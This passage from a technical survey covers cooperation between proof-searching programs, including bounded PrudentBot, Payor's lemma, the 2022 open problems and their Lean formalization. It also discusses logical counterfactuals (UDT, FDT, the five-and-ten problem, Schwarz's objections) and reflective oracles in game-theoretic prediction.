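It is also not known whether a version of PrudentBot with limited searches does what its designers wanted. The idealized PrudentBot can prove that an opponent's search fails because its second test uses the stronger system PA+1. The bounded version that Duclaux and colleagues define has the same budget k for both tests. They could show only that it either cooperates with DUPOC and with its own copy or, if the proofs of failure are too long, defects against both, and they defect in return.

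A larger budget could replace the stronger system. For a fixed opponent, DUPOC can always prove that a search failed if its own budget is large enough to check every case, but two programs cannot each have a larger budget than the other.

### Checking the proofs by computer

Duclaux and colleagues formalized these results in the proof checker Lean, in about 159,000 lines of code. They designed the definitions and decided what to prove, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude language models wrote most of the Lean code. The work took about two months. Lean checks every step, so readers don't have to trust the agents' reasoning, but they still need to judge whether the definitions capture the intended programs and proofs. The results rest on ten such definitions and an existing Lean library for logic.

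About 96,000 of the lines prove that the formal system can check its own proofs with work that grows polynomially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues had assumed a stronger version, in which the work is proportional to the length. The weaker version is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs that are very short compared with k.

### Payor's lemma

A lemma named after the researcher James Payor leads to cooperation by a much shorter route.

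*Payor's lemma.* If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

1. PA proves x → (□x → x), because a true statement follows from anything.
2. So PA proves □x → □(□x → x), since a proof of x can be extended to a proof of □x → x.
3. Together with the assumption, this gives □x → x.
4. PA has now proved □x → x, so it also proves □(□x → x).
5. By the assumption again, PA proves x.

To use the lemma, let E be the statement that all the players cooperate, and let each player's program cooperate if it finds a proof of □E → E. In words, each program cooperates if it can prove that a proof of everyone's cooperation would imply that everyone cooperates. PA can verify from the programs' code that if □E → E has a proof, everyone cooperates. This is the lemma's assumption with E in place of x, so PA proves E. The argument works for any number of players.

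Löb's theorem assumes only □x → x. Payor's lemma assumes something that implies this, as step 3 shows, so it is no stronger than Löb's theorem. Its advantage is that its proof needs neither a self-referential sentence nor the rule □A → □□A, whose counterpart for limited proofs took up most of the Lean code.

The programs are not FairBots, however, and versions with limited searches need care. Against DefectBot, E is false, so □E → E is equivalent to the claim that E has no proof. When the box refers to proofs of any length, PA cannot prove this claim, because it would then prove its own consistency, so the program defects. When the box refers only to proofs up to some length, PA can prove the claim. If that proof fits within the program's search limit, the program would cooperate with DefectBot and get 0. Whether it fits again depends on how long a proof that a search fails has to be.

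### The ten open problems of 2022

Critch and colleagues posed ten open problems. Duclaux and colleagues answered three of them, though one answer holds only for their own formal system, and reduced a fourth to the question about failed searches. The other six appear to be open.

| Problem | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Prove Löb's theorem with a proof that refers to itself, without the usual self-referential sentence | Open |
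| 2. Find when a population containing DUPOCs evolves to reward cooperation that is easy to verify | Open |
| 3. DUPOC against CUPOD | Settled for one formal system: DUPOC defects, CUPOD cooperates |
| 4. Get two DUPOCs to run and cooperate on an ordinary computer | Open |
| 5. CUPOD against CIMCIC | Depends on the cost of proving that searches fail |
| 6. DUPOC against DIMCID | Settled: both defect for large k |
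| 7. Extend provability logic to keep track of proof lengths | Open |
| 8. Make Barasz and Herreshoff's software calculate the budgets that a match requires | Open |
| 9. Build a PrudentBot with limited searches | Settled: it exists, but some of its main matches are undecided |
| 10. In a game with a third, more harmful action, build a program that tries for mutual cooperation and then for mutual defection | Open |

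The first problem is to eliminate the self-referential sentence. Payor's lemma avoids that sentence but starts from a different assumption, so it does not solve the problem. On the second problem, Duclaux and colleagues simulated the evolution of small populations of programs, which gives examples but no general conditions. Their Lean code proves what two DUPOCs would do but does not run their searches, which would take far too long, so it does not solve the fourth problem.

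## Logical counterfactuals: what would follow if a program chose otherwise

DIMCID, the program that defects against everyone, goes wrong because it relies on the "if" of formal logic. An agent that compares its own options has the same problem. If a deterministic program outputs "cooperate", then "this program outputs 'defect'" is false in every possible world, just as 2 + 2 = 5 is. Yet to compare its options, the program has to work out what would follow from defecting. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a *counterpossible*.

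The usual tools can't establish what would follow if a program chose otherwise. In formal logic, anything follows from a falsehood, so "if I defect, I get a million dollars" and "if I defect, I get nothing" are both true of a program that cooperates. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action, which is 0/0 if the agent is certain not to take it. Causal decision theory avoids the division by zero, but in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it has the agent imagine two identical programs acting differently.

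### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm, S, must choose an output given its own source code and an input X that contains all its memories and observations. Dai proposed that S evaluate each possible output by what would follow if S returned it on X, wherever this happens. Any program that calls S or a logically equivalent algorithm with X receives the same output. Dai treated the physical universe as a program that may run S in several places, so the output also appears in any copy or accurate prediction of the agent.

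One of his examples is *counterfactual mugging*. An AI has $100, and a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it gives the AI $10,000 if it predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. If the prediction is always right, an AI that would pay ends up with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while one that would refuse always ends up with $100.

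An agent that has seen heads would normally ignore the tails case and keep its money. Dai's agent still counts both cases, so the theory came to be called *updateless decision theory* (UDT). It will pay even if the predictor is unreliable, as long as its willingness to pay raises the chance of the $10,000 by more than one percentage point.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes an equivalent game. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars, and Bob does best by being honest. Showing a low card reduces Alice's loss to zero. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows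 her card, p is always one half and she always loses 25 cents. An updateless agent therefore hides even a low card.

Dai assumed that S could call on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to form beliefs about what each output would lead to, but this subroutine would have to solve the whole problem of logical counterfactuals. Demski and Garrabrant add that the theory tells an agent to do what its earlier self would have committed to, which makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation, whereas a realistic agent keeps thinking of new possibilities.

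### Logical graphs and proof search

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, examined two ways to make the theory precise.

One approach uses graphs to work out these counterfactuals. A causal decision theorist draws the world as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and evaluates an action by setting its node and recalculating everything downstream. A *logical graph* also has a node for the output of the agent's algorithm. In the copy dilemma, arrows run from this node to both players' actions, so setting it to "cooperate" makes both cooperate, which the agent prefers to both defecting.

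Nobody knows how to draw such a graph from a description of the world. The agent would have to recognize its own algorithm even in a program written in another language or deliberately disguised. If the opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, the graph also needs a separate source of randomness in the right place. Even with a graph, it is unclear how changing one algorithm's output should affect other algorithms that correlate with it but never refer to it, or agents that rely on a rough model of it.

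The other attempt replaces the graph with a search for proofs. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, credits the idea to Vladimir Slepnev, who also proved that two FairBots cooperate. The environment is a program E that contains the agent A, and the agent looks for proofs in PA of statements of the form "if A outputs this action, then E yields this payoff". In Soares and Fallenstein's version, it goes through the payoffs from best to worst, tries every action for each payoff, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof. The copy dilemma then goes as follows:

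1. Payoff 3: there is no proof that cooperating yields 3, and none that defecting does, because the copy would defect too.
2. Payoff 2: there is a proof that cooperating yields 2, because the copy would cooperate too. The agent cooperates.

No one has to tell the agent where its copy is, since a proof about the whole environment takes account of every copy. But the agent needs a device that determines whether a proof exists, which no ordinary computer can do in general. Soares and Fallenstein accepted this because they wanted a definition of the best choice, not a practical program. They were more worried about cases where no suitable proof exists, for instance because the environment is random or contains other agents searching for proofs about this one. Their main concern was that a proof search can succeed and still lead to the wrong action.

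### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The universe program U returns whatever amount the agent program A outputs. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of this form:

"If A outputs 5, then U returns x, and if A outputs 10, then U returns y."

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. The agent outputs 5 if it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, and otherwise outputs 10. Since $10 is worth more than $5, one would expect the agent to find no such proof and take the $10.

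The agent takes the $5 if it searches long enough. Let P be the statement "if A outputs 5, then U returns 5, and if A outputs 10, then U returns 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it, and since 5 is greater than 0, the agent outputs 5.
2. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. A does not output 10, so the second half of P is true as well, like any conditional with a false "if" part.
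4. PA can verify steps 1 to 3 from the two programs' code, so PA proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

For an agent with a limited search, step 5 requires the bounded version of the theorem. The same reasoning leads two FairBots to cooperate.

Researchers call this a *spurious proof*, although the proof is valid and P is true. The agent rejects the $10 because it can prove that taking the $10 would yield nothing, and it can prove this only because it rejects the $10. Thinking for longer would not reveal the mistake. The LessWrong post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. It describes an agent that checks proofs supplied from outside. A malicious supplier can give this agent a spurious proof that a bad action is best, and the proof will pass the check.

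The agent above takes the $10 only by default, which gives the $5 one advantage. A more even-handed agent finds a payoff for each action and takes the better one. Benson-Tilsen showed that its choice depends only on the true payoffs and on which payoff it tries first for each action. If it first looks for proofs that taking the $10 yields 0 and that taking the $5 yields 5, it takes the $5.

### Playing chicken with the universe

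Vladimir Nesov proposed the usual patch. The agent first checks, for each action, whether PA proves that the agent will not take it. If there is such a proof, the agent immediately takes that action.

To see why this works, suppose PA proves "if A outputs 10, then U returns 0". From U's code, PA also proves "if A outputs 10, then U returns 10". Together, these imply that A does not output 10. But a proof of that would make the agent output 10, so PA would have proved a falsehood. If PA proves only true statements, there is no spurious proof, and the agent takes the $10.

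Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe". Trying the highest possible payoff first for every action has the same effect, and Benson-Tilsen proved that no other search order guarantees the best result for this kind of agent. He still found the patch unsatisfying, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is unclear whether an agent that can rewrite its own code would keep the rule, and the rule is hard to transfer to agents that reason with probabilities.

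Soares and Fallenstein's procedure starts with the best payoff, which makes it safe for an agent choosing its own action, but it can fail when used to evaluate another program. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and the program always outputs Low. PA proves that the program does not output Med, so it also proves "if it outputs Med, it gets 3". If the procedure considers Med before High, it identifies Med as the program's best option.

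The patch does not remove every misleading conditional, even when an agent evaluates itself. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, a forum post, describes an agent choosing between two actions. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, while action 2 always yields 5. PA is consistent, so action 1 is better. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 yields 10, and takes action 2 otherwise.

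1. Suppose PA proves that action 1 pays 10. Then the agent takes action 1, and PA can verify this. PA therefore proves that the agent gets 10, and so that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent PA could do this.
2. Since PA is consistent, there is no such proof. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5.
3. PA can itself carry out step 1. It therefore proves that if the agent takes action 1, PA is inconsistent and the payoff is 0.

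So PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0", although action 1 would intuitively yield 10. Playing chicken makes no difference here, because PA cannot prove that the agent avoids action 1. That too would amount to PA proving its own consistency. The post was aimed at Garrabrant's conjecture that genuine consequences can be recognized by their much shorter proofs, but in this case only the wrong consequence has a proof.

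### Modal UDT

The agent in this last example would do better with a stronger proof system, such as PA+1, which adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent. PA+1 proves that action 1 yields 10, so an agent that searches for proofs in PA+1 takes that action. A general theorem of this kind holds for *modal UDT*, a version of the proof-searching agent in provability logic. According to *A primer on provability logic*, Slepnev proposed this reformulation after the logic had proved useful for modal agents. Modal UDT also tries outcomes from best to worst, and its formulas mention the universe only inside boxes, just as a modal agent's formula mentions its opponent only inside boxes.

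The theorem covers problems that are provably "fair", meaning that PA proves that the outcome depends only on which action the agent takes, not on how it decides. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, another forum post, summarizes the original version, in which every such problem has a statement φ such that modal UDT gets the best possible outcome if it searches for proofs in PA plus φ.

1. Let φ be a true list of the outcome that each action brings. PA plus φ then proves that the best action brings the best attainable outcome, so the search ends there at the latest.
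2. Suppose the search ends earlier, with a proof that some action brings an even better outcome. The agent takes that action. Since PA plus φ proves only true statements, the agent really gets this outcome.
3. But no action brings anything better than the best attainable outcome, so the search can't end earlier.

φ can always be a strong enough consistency statement, like the extra axioms of PA+1 or PA+2, which doesn't mention the problem. This answers the objection that the method cheats by using a φ that contains the answer. The later post also proves that modal UDT does at least as well as any rival modal decision theory on a fair problem, if modal UDT's proof system can prove what the rival would do and get.

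No version of modal UDT is best on all fair problems. For any modal decision theory, there is an "evil" problem whose payoffs depend on what the theory would do in that same problem. Taking the action the theory would take gives the second-best outcome, and taking any other action gives the best. The problem is fair because the outcome depends only on the agent's action, but an agent that follows the theory always gets the second-best outcome. A version with a stronger proof system can solve this problem but has an evil problem of its own.

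The theorem also doesn't extend to problems in which someone predicts the agent by searching for proofs, as FairBot does. In one such problem, the agent wins if PA proves that it takes *a*. In another, it wins if PA proves that it does not take *a*. Each is trivial to win alone, but no modal decision theory wins both. In world 0 of the numbered worlds used to calculate matches between modal agents, every statement that begins with a box is true, so the agent cannot tell the problems apart and acts the same in both. PA proves only what holds in every world, so an agent that takes *a* in world 0 can't win the second problem, and an agent that avoids *a* there can't win the first.

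This research first used provability logic to study games between programs, but the resulting optimality theorem is essentially about a single agent whose environment runs it without predicting it. Logical counterfactuals matter most in the cases the theorem doesn't cover, such as environments that predict the agent.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, returned to graphs and made the case to philosophers. A functional decision theorist asks which output of the decision procedure would yield the best outcome, rather than which physical act would. In the copy dilemma, an agent who faces her psychological twin reasons that both are following the same line of thought and will act the same way, so she cooperates.

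The formal definition differs from causal decision theory's mainly in one place. Let V be the value of the outcome, and let do(…) mean setting a node in a graph and recalculating the nodes that depend on it.

- Causal decision theory picks the action *a* with the highest expected V given do(the agent's act = *a*).
- Functional decision theory picks the action *a* with the highest expected V given do(the output of the agent's decision function = *a*).

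The change matters when something depends on the decision function but not on the act. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if she expects the agent to take that box and leave a second one containing $1,000. Her prediction depends on the same function as the agent's choice, so the agent takes only the opaque box, which is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, compared with 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 for taking both.

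Evidential decision theory usually gives the same answer in these two problems. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguished their theory from it with a case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent abstains, because smoking would be bad news. A functional agent who enjoys smoking smokes, because the lesion doesn't depend on anyone's decision procedure. (Some defenders of evidential decision theory deny that it recommends abstaining.)

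Their case against causal decision theory includes a story in which Death predicts perfectly where a man will be tomorrow and waits for him there. Someone offers the man a truly random coin for $1. If he lets it decide where he goes, he has a 50% chance of escaping. A causal agent treats Death's location as independent of his choice and calculates that he has at least a 50% chance without the coin, so he declines it. Causal decision theorists have replies to such cases, but this one shows that holding predictions fixed can leave an agent worse off even without any strange reward for irrationality.

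The 2017 paper also gave more weight to a world of several AIs than MIRI's 2014 agenda had. Yudkowsky and Soares pointed out that programs are easier to copy and often easier to predict than people, and expected AI systems to "frequently enter Newcomblike dilemmas with each other". In one of their examples, ten agents each get $1,000,000 only if all ten vote, and voting costs each agent $1,000. Ten causal agents who know each other's decision theory stay at home unless they already expect the rest to vote. Ten functional agents vote because each realizes that the others are reasoning the same way.

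This requires a graph that shows what would change if the function had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares took the graph as given. They admitted that it was unclear how to construct one, or even whether this kind of graph would be adequate, and called this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. So the theory resolves the copy dilemma only once someone has specified that the two players compute the same function.

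They regarded the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from conjectures that may turn out to be false. The comparison is imperfect, because a mathematician doesn't yet know that the conjecture is false, while an agent may be almost certain what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein gave a better example: if P = NP, so that every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve, much of the Internet's encryption would fail. This claim would still seem sensible after a proof that P ≠ NP. People evidently distinguish good counterpossibles from bad ones, though nobody has a general account of how.

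### Schwarz's objections

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explained why, as a journal referee, he had not recommended publishing the paper as it stood. As a separate matter, he explained why he thought the theory was wrong.

Schwarz's example of a bad recommendation is blackmail. Someone can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer who is very good, but not perfect, at predicting who will pay. An agent following functional decision theory refuses, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz objected that this person is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option. He conceded that neither side could prove its verdict from neutral premises.

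Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that functional agents end up richer. Schwarz answered that among people already facing the blackmailer, those who pay do better, and that functional agents do better only if one also counts how rarely they are blackmailed. A commenter objected that with a perfect predictor, functional agents would never receive the threat, and with a fallible one, they would receive it rarely enough to come out ahead on average. Schwarz accepted the point about averages for selfish agents but thought a better test was how a theory performs across many decision problems, regardless of how they arose. This is much the same disagreement as the one about whether an agent facing its copy chooses an act or an algorithm.

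A commenter quoted another reply, from the LessWrong user dxu, that the person receiving the threat may be only hypothetical, part of the blackmailer's prediction, and that refusing makes this likely. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. Dxu's argument is stronger for a program, because if a predictor works by running the program's code, the program may be unable to tell whether it is in the simulation or the real situation.

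Schwarz also described a case in which functional agents seem to do worse even on average. A man knows that having children will make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. So he has children and is miserable, while a causal agent would decline and be happy. The same commenter replied that if every ancestor had followed the theory with certainty, the story would contradict itself, because someone must have started the chain for another reason. This objection does not apply to the version Schwarz said he meant, in which the father only probably followed the theory.

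He suggested building agents that resist blackmail and cooperate with their twins by keeping causal decision theory and changing what the agents want instead. A proud agent would rather be ruined than pay, and an agent who cares about her twin as much as herself will cooperate. Such preferences may well explain how people behave. But changing what agents want changes the payoffs, as sympathy for CooperateBot does, so it doesn't solve the original copy dilemma.

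Schwarz's technical objections are harder to answer, because they don't depend on anyone's intuitions about blackmail. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If functional agents reasoned this way, every outcome would follow from every action they don't take. If they don't, some rule must determine which mathematical facts stay fixed, and Yudkowsky and Soares gave none. For example, when an agent supposes that the theory gives a different answer in one problem, may it assume that the theory's answers to other problems stay the same? Schwarz also doubted that the agent's beliefs under such a supposition would still obey the laws of probability. He wondered why the theory needs impossible suppositions at all, since an agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes a certain action, which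 is an ordinary possibility. But the agent would still have to work out how its copies and predictors would differ in that case.

### Logical induction and learning from exploration

In 2016 Garrabrant and other MIRI researchers published a method that seemed able to replace part of Dai's "mathematical intuition". A *logical inductor* assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. These probabilities can serve as prices for bets that pay $1 if a statement is true. By definition, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount. A logical inductor therefore learns patterns long before it can prove them. For instance, it learns to assign about 10% to each possible value of a distant digit of pi, unless there is a quick way to predict the digit better.

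An agent with such probabilities can be uncertain about its own action even though the action follows from its code, so it can calculate what to expect from each option without dividing by zero. But as it learns how it behaves, the probability of an action it never takes shrinks towards zero, and little prevents its expectations about that action from being absurd. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that almost always goes left. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case much else would go wrong too. It therefore expects going right to be terrible, so it goes left.

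One possible remedy is *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent occasionally takes each action at a moment it cannot predict and learns from the result. This solves the five-and-ten problem if the agent faces it often enough, because the agent eventually takes the $10 bill and finds that it is worth $10. But exploration shows only what happens when an action comes as a surprise. Suppose someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might pay well because the interviewer can't foresee it, but the interviewer would reject an applicant who had a policy of stealing.

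Exploration can also destroy cooperation between copies. Suppose two copies usually cooperate and explore at independent random times. When one defects at random, the other is almost always cooperating, so the defector gets 3 instead of 2. Each copy learns that defecting gets more, and before long both defect and get 1. After that, a copy that cooperates at random gets 0, so both keep defecting.

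Demski and Garrabrant still listed logical counterfactuals among the major open problems in 2019. People choose the larger bill without difficulty, even when they know in advance that they will, but simple formal agents can fail to. The researchers took this as a sign that nobody understands what people are doing. They were not worried that future machines would actually leave $10 bills lying around. Some later work sets the question aside. Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies when an agent that can modify itself would keep its own design. Its formalism does not treat causality explicitly, and relies on the description of each decision problem to specify what a modification can affect.

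At the end of 2026, researchers still had no generally accepted account of logical counterfactuals. Unlike the open questions about proof lengths, the problem has no precise statement that someone could prove or refute. Researchers can prove what a given decision procedure does in a given problem, but they have no agreed definition of a correct logical counterfactual to check the procedure against.

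## Reflective oracles: agents that predict equally powerful agents

MIRI's researchers also studied agents that predict each other using probabilities instead of proofs. This work began with a gap in AIXI, the standard mathematical model of a single perfect reasoner.

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. It gives every environment that a program could simulate a prior probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. It updates these probabilities on what it observes and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. If the true environment is among its hypotheses, its predictions converge to the truth. But no program can compute what AIXI does, partly because AIXI has to weigh programs that may run forever. A world containing a second AIXI is therefore not among its hypotheses, and as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues explain in *Embedded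 Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the convergence guarantee does not apply there.

More computing power does not let an agent predict equally powerful agents. An agent with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program ever stops, could predict every ordinary program, but not another agent with the same device. Such a reasoner has to be more powerful than everything in its environment. An AI without equals could meet this requirement, but two equally capable AIs could not both meet it.

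In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) approached the problem from game theory. Game theory gives players a special status, although in the real world they are "no more fundamentally special than rocks or clouds". Fallenstein and colleagues wanted an agent that could predict other agents while treating them as ordinary parts of its environment.

### An oracle that may answer at random

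A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that may toss coins and may call the same oracle. Each question names a program M and a probability p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. For a program that always halts with output 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers no.
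- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any odds.

The third rule prevents paradoxes. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above one half, the oracle would have to answer yes, so q would be 1 and the program would never output 1. If it were below one half, the oracle would have to answer no, so q would be 0 and the program would always output 1. Only q = ½ is consistent, because it puts the program's probability of outputting 1 exactly at the threshold, where the oracle may answer at random.

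### Matching pennies

An agent with two actions needs only one call to the oracle to choose the better one. Fallenstein and colleagues gave each agent a helper program that works out what would happen if the agent took each action while everything the action does not affect stayed the same. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the helper outputs 1 with this probability:

(1 + payoff of the first action − payoff of the second action) / 2

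The helper outputs 1 with probability above one half exactly when the first action has the higher expected payoff. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half, and takes the first action if the answer is yes. The helper has to run the other agents' programs, but each of those only calls the oracle once, so the simulations don't go on forever.

In matching pennies, the first player gets 1 if the two choices match, the second gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. Let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second player choose heads.

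1. The first player expects b from heads and 1 − b from tails, so the first helper outputs 1 with probability b. The second player expects 1 − a from heads and a from tails, so the second helper outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.
2. If b were above ½, the oracle would make the first player choose heads every time. Then a would be 1, the second player would always choose tails, and b would be 0, a contradiction.
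3. If b were below ½, the first player would always choose tails. The second would then always choose heads, and b would be 1, another contradiction.
4. So b is ½. If a were anything other than ½, the second player would strictly prefer one side and b would be 0 or 1. So a is ½ too.

This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Each agent is indifferent between heads and tails, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers rather than from coins the agents toss themselves.

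Fallenstein and colleagues proved that this holds in general. In any game with finitely many players and actions, agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle follows its rules for the questions they ask. If the payoffs are rational numbers, every Nash equilibrium of the game comes from some reflective oracle. If a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play.

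### Why a reflective oracle exists

The proof considers tables that list, for every question, the probability that the oracle answers yes. Any such table determines the probability that each program outputs 1. These output probabilities determine which tables would be accurate. An entry must be 1 if the program's probability of outputting 1 is above the question's threshold and 0 if it is below, and can be anything from 0 to 1 if the two are equal. A reflective oracle is a fixed point, meaning a table that is accurate about the programs that use it.

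An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a reflective oracle exists, provided the oracle can randomize. Otherwise, for the contrary program above, the accurate answer would jump from yes to no as q passes one half, and no value of q would be a fixed point. Allowing every value at the threshold fills the jump and puts the fixed point at one half. Economists also use Kakutani's theorem to prove that finite games have Nash equilibria, which makes the link between oracles and equilibria less surprising.

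This proof gives no way to find the oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a procedure that approximates one. It goes through the questions in order, tries answers on an ever finer grid, and backtracks when they prove inconsistent. Its answers converge to those of a reflective oracle, but there is no general way to know how close they are at any point. Computer scientists call an oracle that can be approximated this way *limit-computable*, but the procedure is still far from a practical algorithm.

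### Prediction without cooperation

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents defect. After dividing the usual payoffs by 3 to fit the scale, defecting yields ⅓ more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. The helper for "defect" therefore outputs 1 with probability (1 + ⅓)/2 = ⅔, and the oracle must answer yes. Like other causal decision theorists, these agents defect even against an exact copy.

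FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself because its rule makes its action depend on the opponent's. The oracle agents predict each other just as well, but they use their predictions only to find a best response, so neither gives the other a reason to cooperate.

A programmer could combine the two ideas by writing a program that cooperates if the oracle reports that the opponent is more likely than not to cooperate. When two such programs meet, the oracle's rules allow both to cooperate, both to defect, or each to choose at random with equal odds. Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection between two FairBots, but here cooperation would depend on which oracle the programs shared.

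### The grain of truth problem

The agents discussed so far know the game and each other's programs. Players who must learn how their opponents behave face a harder problem. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, see each other's moves, and choose the best reply to their current beliefs. They proved that such players eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, a condition known as a "grain of truth".

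The condition is hard to meet. Leike and colleagues give the example of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player believes the other will cooperate until some fixed round or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to any such beliefs is another strategy of the same kind, so the condition holds. The players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever after some round. But if the players also consider Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may no longer be among the strategies they consider. Adding that reply changes the players' beliefs, which changes their best replies, and so on. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that class.

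Leike and colleagues solved it by using the class of all strategies that a program can carry out with access to a given reflective oracle. The class contains every computable strategy. A program with the oracle can also compute a weighted mixture of the whole class, which represents a player's beliefs. It can compute a best reply to those beliefs too, because it only has to query the oracle about which action is worth more. An AIXI built on this class can therefore consider worlds that contain others like itself.

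Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies if the agents know the game and it repeats, but agents who don't know the game can keep using a poor strategy forever. Leike and colleagues describe two agents who play matching pennies without knowing it. The first repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the rounds, while the second always chooses heads and wins one third. Either could win every round by changing strategy, but neither ever does, because each started out almost certain that any departure from its routine would bring zero reward forever.

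Agents that explore more avoid this trap. In *Thompson sampling*, an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. In any computable game, if all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best reply approaches 1, even if they don't initially know that other agents exist. They may still be wrong about what would happen in situations that never arise.

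Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) judged that the 2016 paper, which two of them, Leike and Taylor, had also written, did not fully state or prove the result for known repeated games. Their paper, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, proves it. The earlier paper had also assumed that players know their opponents reason in the same way, and the new paper shows that this assumption is unnecessary.

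Wyeth and colleagues also explain how their result escapes earlier impossibility theorems. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had shown that after a tiny random amount is added to each payoff, players in games like matching pennies almost never find two actions exactly equally good. The players therefore have no reason to randomize, and they fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class of games is countable, so it excludes arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. The oracle also determines how to treat programs that may never halt, which gives it enough influence over the players' beliefs to make two actions exactly equal in value. The reply is sound, but it requires the oracle to balance the players' beliefs very precisely.

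### Everyone needs the same oracle

All these results assume that the agents share one oracle. Suppose two drivers approach each other and each can keep left or right. One reflective oracle predicts that both will keep left, and another predicts that both will keep right. Each is accurate if both drivers use it, but if they use different ones, the cars collide. Sharing an oracle therefore partly replaces an agreement made beforehand, although the agents never communicate.

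Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify in the real world. They think it is most reasonable when a single agent predicts both itself and its surroundings, and suggest more speculatively that it might also fit members of a common culture or the parts of one mind. Separately built AIs would have no obvious reason to share an oracle. Two FairBots in a program game must also be able to use a common proof system, but their programmers can at least check this from the code.

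### Agents that also predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues, a team at Google that includes Hutter, gave their *embedded* agents beliefs about whole universes that include the agents themselves. These agents therefore predict their own actions as well as their observations, whereas AIXI predicts only its observations. They follow evidential decision theory, so an agent treats an action it is considering as evidence about which universe it is in, including what similar agents there will do.

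In one example, two identical agents repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma and care only about the current round. They don't know they are identical. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise assumes the other's strategy was drawn independently from some prior. With this report's payoffs, cooperating is better once an agent thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

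Suppose α is 0.3, and a strategy drawn from the prior would defect in the first round with probability ½ and in both of the first two rounds with probability ¼. The agents defect in round 1. Each sees that the other made the same choice, which raises the probability that the other is a copy to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × ½), or about 0.46, so they defect again. After round 2 the probability is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × ¼), or about 0.63, and they cooperate from then on.

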